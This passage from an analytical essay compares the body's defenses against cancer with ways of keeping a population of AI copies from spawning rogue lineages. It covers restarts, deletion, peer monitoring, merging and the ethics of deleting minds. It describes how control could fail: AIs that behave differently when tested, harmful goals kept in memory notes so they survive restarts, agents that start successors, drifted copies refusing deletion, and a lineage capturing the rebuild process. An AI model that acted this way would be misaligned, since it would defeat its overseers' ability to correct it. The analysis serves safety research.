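Designers, unlike whales, can build many trial systems, see how some of them fail, and correct the design before anyone depends on it. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose from competition that emerges without anyone choosing it. Trials would be the deliberate kind, in which people decide what counts as success, and even a singleton could run them.

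Trials would be much faster than selection between bodies. In the earlier example, a protective gene variant took about 135 generations to reach half of an animal population. If that population had 10,000 members, more than a million animals lived and died in that time. Designers who find a weakness in one trial system can correct all the others the same day. They can also write a rogue instruction into an instance's notes and see which barriers stop it, instead of waiting for a dangerous change to happen.

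Very rare failures are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system has less than a 1% chance of an escape during its life, designers would need about 300 full-length trials without an escape, since 0.99^299 is about 5%. For the smallest system in the table, that means running 300 trial systems of a million copies each for ten years. Designers can't test a system meant to last 1,000 years this way before it is needed, unless they can speed up the copies and everything they interact with.

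Testing the barriers one at a time takes far less effort. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would give the same confidence that a barrier misses fewer than one attempt in 1,000. If five such barriers failed independently, together they would let through only one attempt in a million billion. But separate tests can't show whether the barriers fail independently. Designers would have to test each attempt against several barriers together. Showing that even two barriers jointly miss fewer than one attempt in a million would take about three million attempts. Software can run that many, but not the three million billion needed to test all five together.

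Trials may also differ from real use in ways that hide a problem. Under Crawley and Tanaka's model, a small group of agents might die out where a large one would grow. An AI that can recognize a trial might behave differently in it. Testing 1,000 systems with the same weights also provides much less evidence than testing 1,000 different animals. If a flaw appears only in a situation that no trial includes, every system will pass.

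The biggest difference is that selection between bodies doesn't require anyone to understand what went wrong. An animal that dies young from a cancer unknown to science still leaves fewer offspring, but designers correct only the failures they notice. If they keep whichever design produced the fewest detected rogue lineages, they may end up with one whose rogue lineages are hard to detect, much as a cancer drug leaves the cells it can't kill.

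A singleton could reduce this problem by continuing the trials while it runs. It could divide itself into regions with different designs, keep them largely separate, and rebuild failed regions using the designs of those that have not failed. Bostrom's definition allows this, since a singleton can contain many different ways of life. This arrangement would restore selection between bodies within a single system, and the other regions could learn from small failures. But all the regions would still share the same process for deciding which ones to rebuild. A lineage that gained control of that process could have its own region copied everywhere. A tumor has no comparable target, because no organ decides which animals in a population will breed.

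### Is a rogue lineage inevitable?

The forum post about robots that build other robots conjectures that some robot in any such swarm will eventually abandon the common goal and escape detection. If that robot can build others, its lineage could take the resources that the rest need. The post describes four ways this could begin. Unfamiliar surroundings could cause a robot to reason badly, an error could corrupt the blueprint from which it builds others, its goal could drift because it had run too long without a reset, or an enemy could mislead it. As evidence, the post points out that the immune system hasn't solved cancer in over 200 million years.

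The conjecture holds for any system whose risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. With a 0.1% chance of disaster in every century, the total risk passes 50% after about 69,000 years and keeps rising toward certainty. But if the chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is about 0.2%. Disaster is therefore inevitable only if operators can't keep lowering the risk, and the post gives no reason why they couldn't. Growth makes this harder, because if the number of robots doubled every century, the risk per robot would have to fall by three quarters each century for the system's risk to halve. Nobody can promise that such progress will continue forever, but it doesn't have to for the risk to stay low over a few thousand years.

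The post also concludes too quickly that a swarm is lost once one robot goes wrong. Mild rogue lineages are practically inevitable in a human body, as the mutant clones in the healthy esophagus show, but most of them never become cancers. An elephant's defenses cut its cancers to a tiny fraction of what its size and lifespan would otherwise produce. Selection stopped there at least partly because removing the remaining cancers would have benefited the animals too little, so the persistence of cancer doesn't show that better defenses were impossible.

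The four routes are not equally plausible either. Random damage to a blueprint is the most like a mutation and the easiest to prevent, since a checksum would reveal it. Drift and unfamiliar surroundings are more serious, because error correction doesn't stop them. Physical robots are easier to control than software in one respect. A robot that builds others needs metal, motors and a place to work, so a multiplying lineage would be slower and harder to hide than copies on a network. The post ends by allowing that engineers might delay the problem long enough for most practical purposes, just as animals' defenses only delay cancer.

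## Which of the body's defenses could a population of AI copies have?

A population of AI copies could have a rough counterpart to each of the body's main defenses against cancer. Operators could also restart every copy from a saved state, which no body can do with its cells. Restarts could make rogue lineages far rarer, but only if they erase everything that one copy passes to the next. They also erase what the copies have learned.

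| Defense in the body | Counterpart among AI copies | How well the counterpart works |
|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | Exact copying of weights | Better against random errors, useless against learned changes |
| Apoptosis | Planned deletion | Needs no one to notice a fault, but something has to enforce it |
| Short-lived cells renewed by stem cells | Short-lived copies of a protected saved state | Better, because the saved state does not age |
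| Immune surveillance | Checks by other copies | Probably weaker if the checkers have the same weights |
| None | Restarting every copy | Very powerful against slow, many-step changes |

### Deletion and renewal

Exact copying doesn't prevent changes that come from what an instance learns or writes down after it starts, so the other defenses have to deal with them.

An AI instance could shut itself down when it detected a fault, as a damaged cell does in apoptosis, but an instance whose goals had changed might not treat the change as a fault. Deleting every instance after a fixed time, whatever its condition, is more dependable. This is closer to the limit telomeres put on cell division than to apoptosis. A cell can get past that limit by switching on telomerase, because the instructions for making it are in the cell's own DNA, but an operator can keep the deletion timer outside the instance,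 where the instance can't change it.

Deleting copies on a schedule also removes faults that nobody has found. The gut similarly sheds its surface cells after a few days, whether or not they are mutant. This defense is limited because the stem cells that replace them gain mutations throughout life. An AI's saved state does not have this weakness, since it stays the same however many copies an operator makes from it.

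### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related brain emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group would combine short-lived copies with a protected original. It would test copies of a saved emulation thoroughly to learn its loyalties, then run as many more copies as it needed. The copies would accept deletion before their values could drift.

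A superorganism could also limit its own copying, a restraint that cancer cells have lost. Shulman points out that if an improved emulation made as many copies as it could, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of computing, and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little. Members with stable, shared values could limit their numbers without a law forcing them to.

In Shulman's account, competition favors this defense, although it often works against costly ones. A fresh copy of an emulation at its most alert does more work than a tired one, so a group that freely deletes and replaces its members can outbid one whose members insist on surviving. But he warns that competition could also push groups to alter their members in ways that raise output but risk insanity or changed values.

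The scheme has two weak points. For jobs that take longer than one short life, Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the job requires, but any change in the copy's values by then becomes part of the new starting point. The scheme also relies on copies consenting to deletion, and those whose values have drifted, which are the most important to delete, may no longer consent.

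### Resetting an institution

Shulman returned to the subject in *AGI and Lock-in*, which he wrote with Finnveden and Riedel. They ask whether an institution run by AIs with roughly human abilities could pursue one goal for millions of years. One difficulty is that a goal is usually defined in terms of other concepts. If an AI is told to preserve democracy, its goal will change if its understanding of democracy changes.

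Forethought's main remedy is to return AIs to a well-tested state as often as possible, though it concedes that AIs could not act competently in the world if every system were constantly reset. AIs with short tasks could restart often. Those that need long experience would keep it but have less power, and AIs that have changed less would supervise them. For a difficult new decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

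Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They assume that people have already learned to build AIs with the intended goals, and that the institution has no serious rivals and has the time and resources for slow, expensive methods.

### How much restarts could reduce the risk

The multistage formula shows why restarts could be so effective. Suppose a lineage needs *k* changes to escape, each with a small chance *u* of happening in a year. With *N* lines of copies and a lifetime of *T* years, the risk without restarts is

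*R* = *N* × (*uT*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

Now divide the lifetime into *m* equal periods and restart every line at the end of each, erasing all its changes. To escape, a line must collect all *k* changes within one period of *T* ÷ *m* years. The risk in that period is

*N* × (*uT* ÷ *m*)^*k* ÷ *k*! = *R* ÷ *m*^*k*

There are *m* periods, so the risk for the whole lifetime is *m* times as large, or

*R* ÷ *m*^(*k*−1)

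| Changes needed | Risk divided by, with 10 periods | With 100 periods | With 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1 million billion |

With six changes and 100 periods, the risk falls by a factor of 100^5, or 10 billion. If doctors could return all of a person's cells to their newborn state that often, a 4% lifetime risk of a six-step cancer would fall to one in 250 billion. The nearest thing in nature is reproduction, which starts a new body from a single cell but doesn't reset the cells of the old one.

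The 10 billion figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Bieuville, Tissot and colleagues (2023) note in *Modeling of senescent cell dynamics predicts a late‐life decrease in cancer incidence* that models of this kind are poor at predicting how cancer varies with age and between species. Nobody knows how many changes an AI lineage would need to go rogue, or whether those changes would arise independently.

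### What a restart can miss

A restart erases only what is inside the copy. In the coding company whose agents learned to start two successors for long jobs, restarting all 1,000 instances would change nothing if each new one read its predecessor's handover note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) lists three places where a claim can outlast a session: a profile of the user, a memory file, and reusable skills such as scripts and templates. In tests described in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a harmful goal also persisted in an agent's memory through several unrelated sessions.

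Even a few surviving changes greatly weaken the protection. The table shows this for six changes and 100 periods, assuming that the earliest changes go into notes that persist through every restart.

| Changes that survive restarts | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|
| None | 10 billion |
| The first | 33 million |
| The first two | 200,000 |
| The first three | 2,000 |
| The first four | 33 |
| The first five | 1 |

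If restarts always miss the same one in 1,000 lineages, those lineages keep building up changes, and the total risk can't fall by more than a factor of 1,000. The operator can't reach a lineage that has already moved to someone else's computers.

A partial restart may also be less effective than it seems. Many coding tools replace an agent's working memory with a summary when it fills up. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied models that had drifted away from an assistant's manner during long coding sessions, and found that such summaries did not reliably restore it.

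If the saved state has a flaw, restarts may make things worse, because they delete any instance that had noticed the flaw and learned to work around it. The same applies if an operator accidentally includes a bad habit when updating the saved state.

Finally, restarts don't reduce the risk of an escape that takes a single step, because each new period offers the same chance as the last. An agent that can plan may reduce several steps to nearly one, and then a monthly restart will usually come too late.

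### Checks by other copies

Immune cells have to distinguish the body's own healthy cells from altered ones. This is easier with AI copies, because an operator can keep the original and compare later copies with it. But copies are supposed to change as they learn. Forethought suggests that a less experienced version could judge whether a more experienced one had broken a rule that it never wanted broken. This should work for gross violations, but it is less clear what to do when the more experienced copy has a good reason that the other doesn't yet understand.

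*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons for AI safety from features of the immune system, including its diversity. The body has many kinds of immune cells with a wide range of receptors, so what one misses another may catch. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so adding more copies helps little. A population could use checkers with different training, but then it would depend partly on AIs that were not copies of the original.

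Having many copies also helps with detection. Chassang argues that a central monitor can't observe every interaction in a large population, but agents near a misbehaving one may see what it does. Immune cells are similarly spread throughout the body. However, an AI that reads another's reasoning may be persuaded by it, whereas a T cell doesn't become cancerous by touching a cancer cell. Forethought acknowledges that testers could drift after exposure to the same information as the AI they were testing.

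### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Robin Hanson objected in a 2011 reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that a system of short-lived copies would innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge all they have learned into one mind. A single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

Recent work on language models answers much of this objection. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one model and then combined them into a single model of the same size. They averaged the weights of the specialists and the original, then trained the resulting model on questions from each field, with that field's specialist guiding its answers word by word. The final model achieved 97.0% of the specialists' average gain over the original. It beat one specialist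 and scored less than a point below each of the other five. Developers already use similar methods, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists.

Results from simpler merging methods fit Hanson's prediction better. In Liang and colleagues' test, the best method that combined weights without further training recovered only 42.3% of the gain. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found that merging several specialist customer-support models did not match training one model on all their tasks, and that merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score.

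Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a more ambitious possibility, in which a central AI keeps sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they learn. Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. The experiments so far have combined a handful of models that developers deliberately trained as specialists. Merging thousands of copies that have each learned different things at work is much harder.

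Merging also creates a danger that Hanson doesn't discuss, which is that the original may take in its copies' bad habits along with their skills. Merging experienced copies into the original is like sending a tissue's surface cells back to become stem cells, which the body never does. As with subliminal learning, reviewers might not find the bad habit in the training text. Forethought describes a more cautious method, which is to find the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it the new skill, and then test the result.

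Hanson's other main objection is that values may be impossible to separate from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He observes that organisms and organizations share values more fully on small scales than on large ones. For example, a team shares values more fully than a nation does. Even if closer agreement were beneficial, he would expect somewhat larger groups, not a single worldwide one. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values. Copies could even agree, before they existed, to end when they could no longer pay for their computing.

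Forethought largely accepts the point about separating values, and designed its system of resets for AIs whose goals are mixed up with everything else they know. Resets also avoid much of the work of finding divergent values, because they erase a change whether or not anyone has detected it. That work remains for copies that have to keep their experience.

Hanson's critics have two replies about scale. In the forum post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai argues that copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could coordinate far more easily than human employees, so organizations could grow much larger. A commenter in the forum discussion *link robin hanson on carl shulmans recent paper* adds that a large system can tolerate some rebels if they are few and weak. Healthy tissue similarly tolerates mutant clones, but those clones have limited space. Rebels that could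 copy themselves onto new machines might not stay few.

### False alarms, lost learning and stagnation

Overactive defenses harm a body by causing autoimmune disease and, as in the mice with overactive p53, early aging. False alarms are the software counterpart of autoimmune disease. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) makes this comparison for a filter that quarantines suspicious training data. If the filter is too strict, it removes clean examples the AI needs.

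Among AI copies, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose ten copies in a million have gone rogue, and a check catches 99% of rogue copies but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about ten rogue copies and 10,000 good ones. The loss is small if restarting a flagged copy erases only an hour's work, but if it erases months of learning a job, the operator will be tempted to loosen the check.

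Scheduled restarts cause no false alarms, but each one discards useful learning. Suppose an instance needs two days to learn a company's software before it can do useful work. Restarting every 100 days wastes 2% of its time, every ten days 20%, and every four days half. If escape takes six changes, shortening the interval from 100 days to ten cuts the risk by a factor of 100,000, while shortening it from ten days to four cuts the risk only about another hundredfold and wastes far more time.

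Most of what AI copies learn after deployment is now stored in notes, not in their weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes language models as "largely static" once deployed, and proposes a way for them to build new facts into their weights. The more models learn this way, the more knowledge they will lose if they are returned to old weights.

Biology suggests that strong defenses need not always harm the body. The "super p53" mice, whose p53 responds strongly only to damage, did not age early, and *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* reports that such mice live longer than usual if they also have an extra copy of a second tumor-suppressor gene. AI operators could likewise reserve their harshest measures for copies that show signs of trouble, but they would then have to detect the trouble first, which isn't necessary with scheduled restarts.

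Restarts have one clear advantage over the body's methods. An operator can replace a worn-out copy with a fresh one without letting the most competitive copies multiply. In the body, competition between cells can clear out worn ones, but, as *How and why does aging occur?* explains, it can also favor cheaters. Without that competition, feeble cells may accumulate.

But a saved state that never changes becomes out of date as the world changes. An institution that greatly feared drift could prevent this by stopping the world from changing. Forethought describes this extreme, in which the institution halts progress in philosophy, then in technology and society, so that its AIs never meet a question their makers hadn't considered. Such an institution might fail to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It would also preserve its founders' moral mistakes, because a reset erases improvements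 in values along with any drift.

### Deleting minds that may matter

Unlike a cell's self-destruction, deleting an AI might raise a moral question of its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that frequent resets and some of their tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. Because AIs may also matter morally, the three ask whether an institution that treated AIs this way would be a moral catastrophe. They leave the question open, noting that people might design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm. They say the possibility is worth understanding anyway, because unscrupulous people might build such an institution.

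If the system ran a million copies at a time and replaced each one after an hour, it would delete nearly nine billion copies a year. In his paper, Shulman counts deleting enormous numbers of emulations as a drawback of his scheme.

How bad this would be depends partly on what survival means. On one view that Shulman discusses, psychological continuity is what matters, so deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy from the night before would be no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening out. On another view, each copy is a separate individual whose life ends when it is deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying the person dies.

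Frequent restarts are kinder if only lost memories and experiences matter, because each restart erases less, but they are worse if every deletion is a death, because they cause more deaths.

Shulman suggests choosing emulations partly for their willingness to accept deletion and using psychological methods to strengthen that willingness. Consent would help, but a copy selected and trained to agree might do so even if deletion harmed it, so its consent is weaker evidence than it appears.
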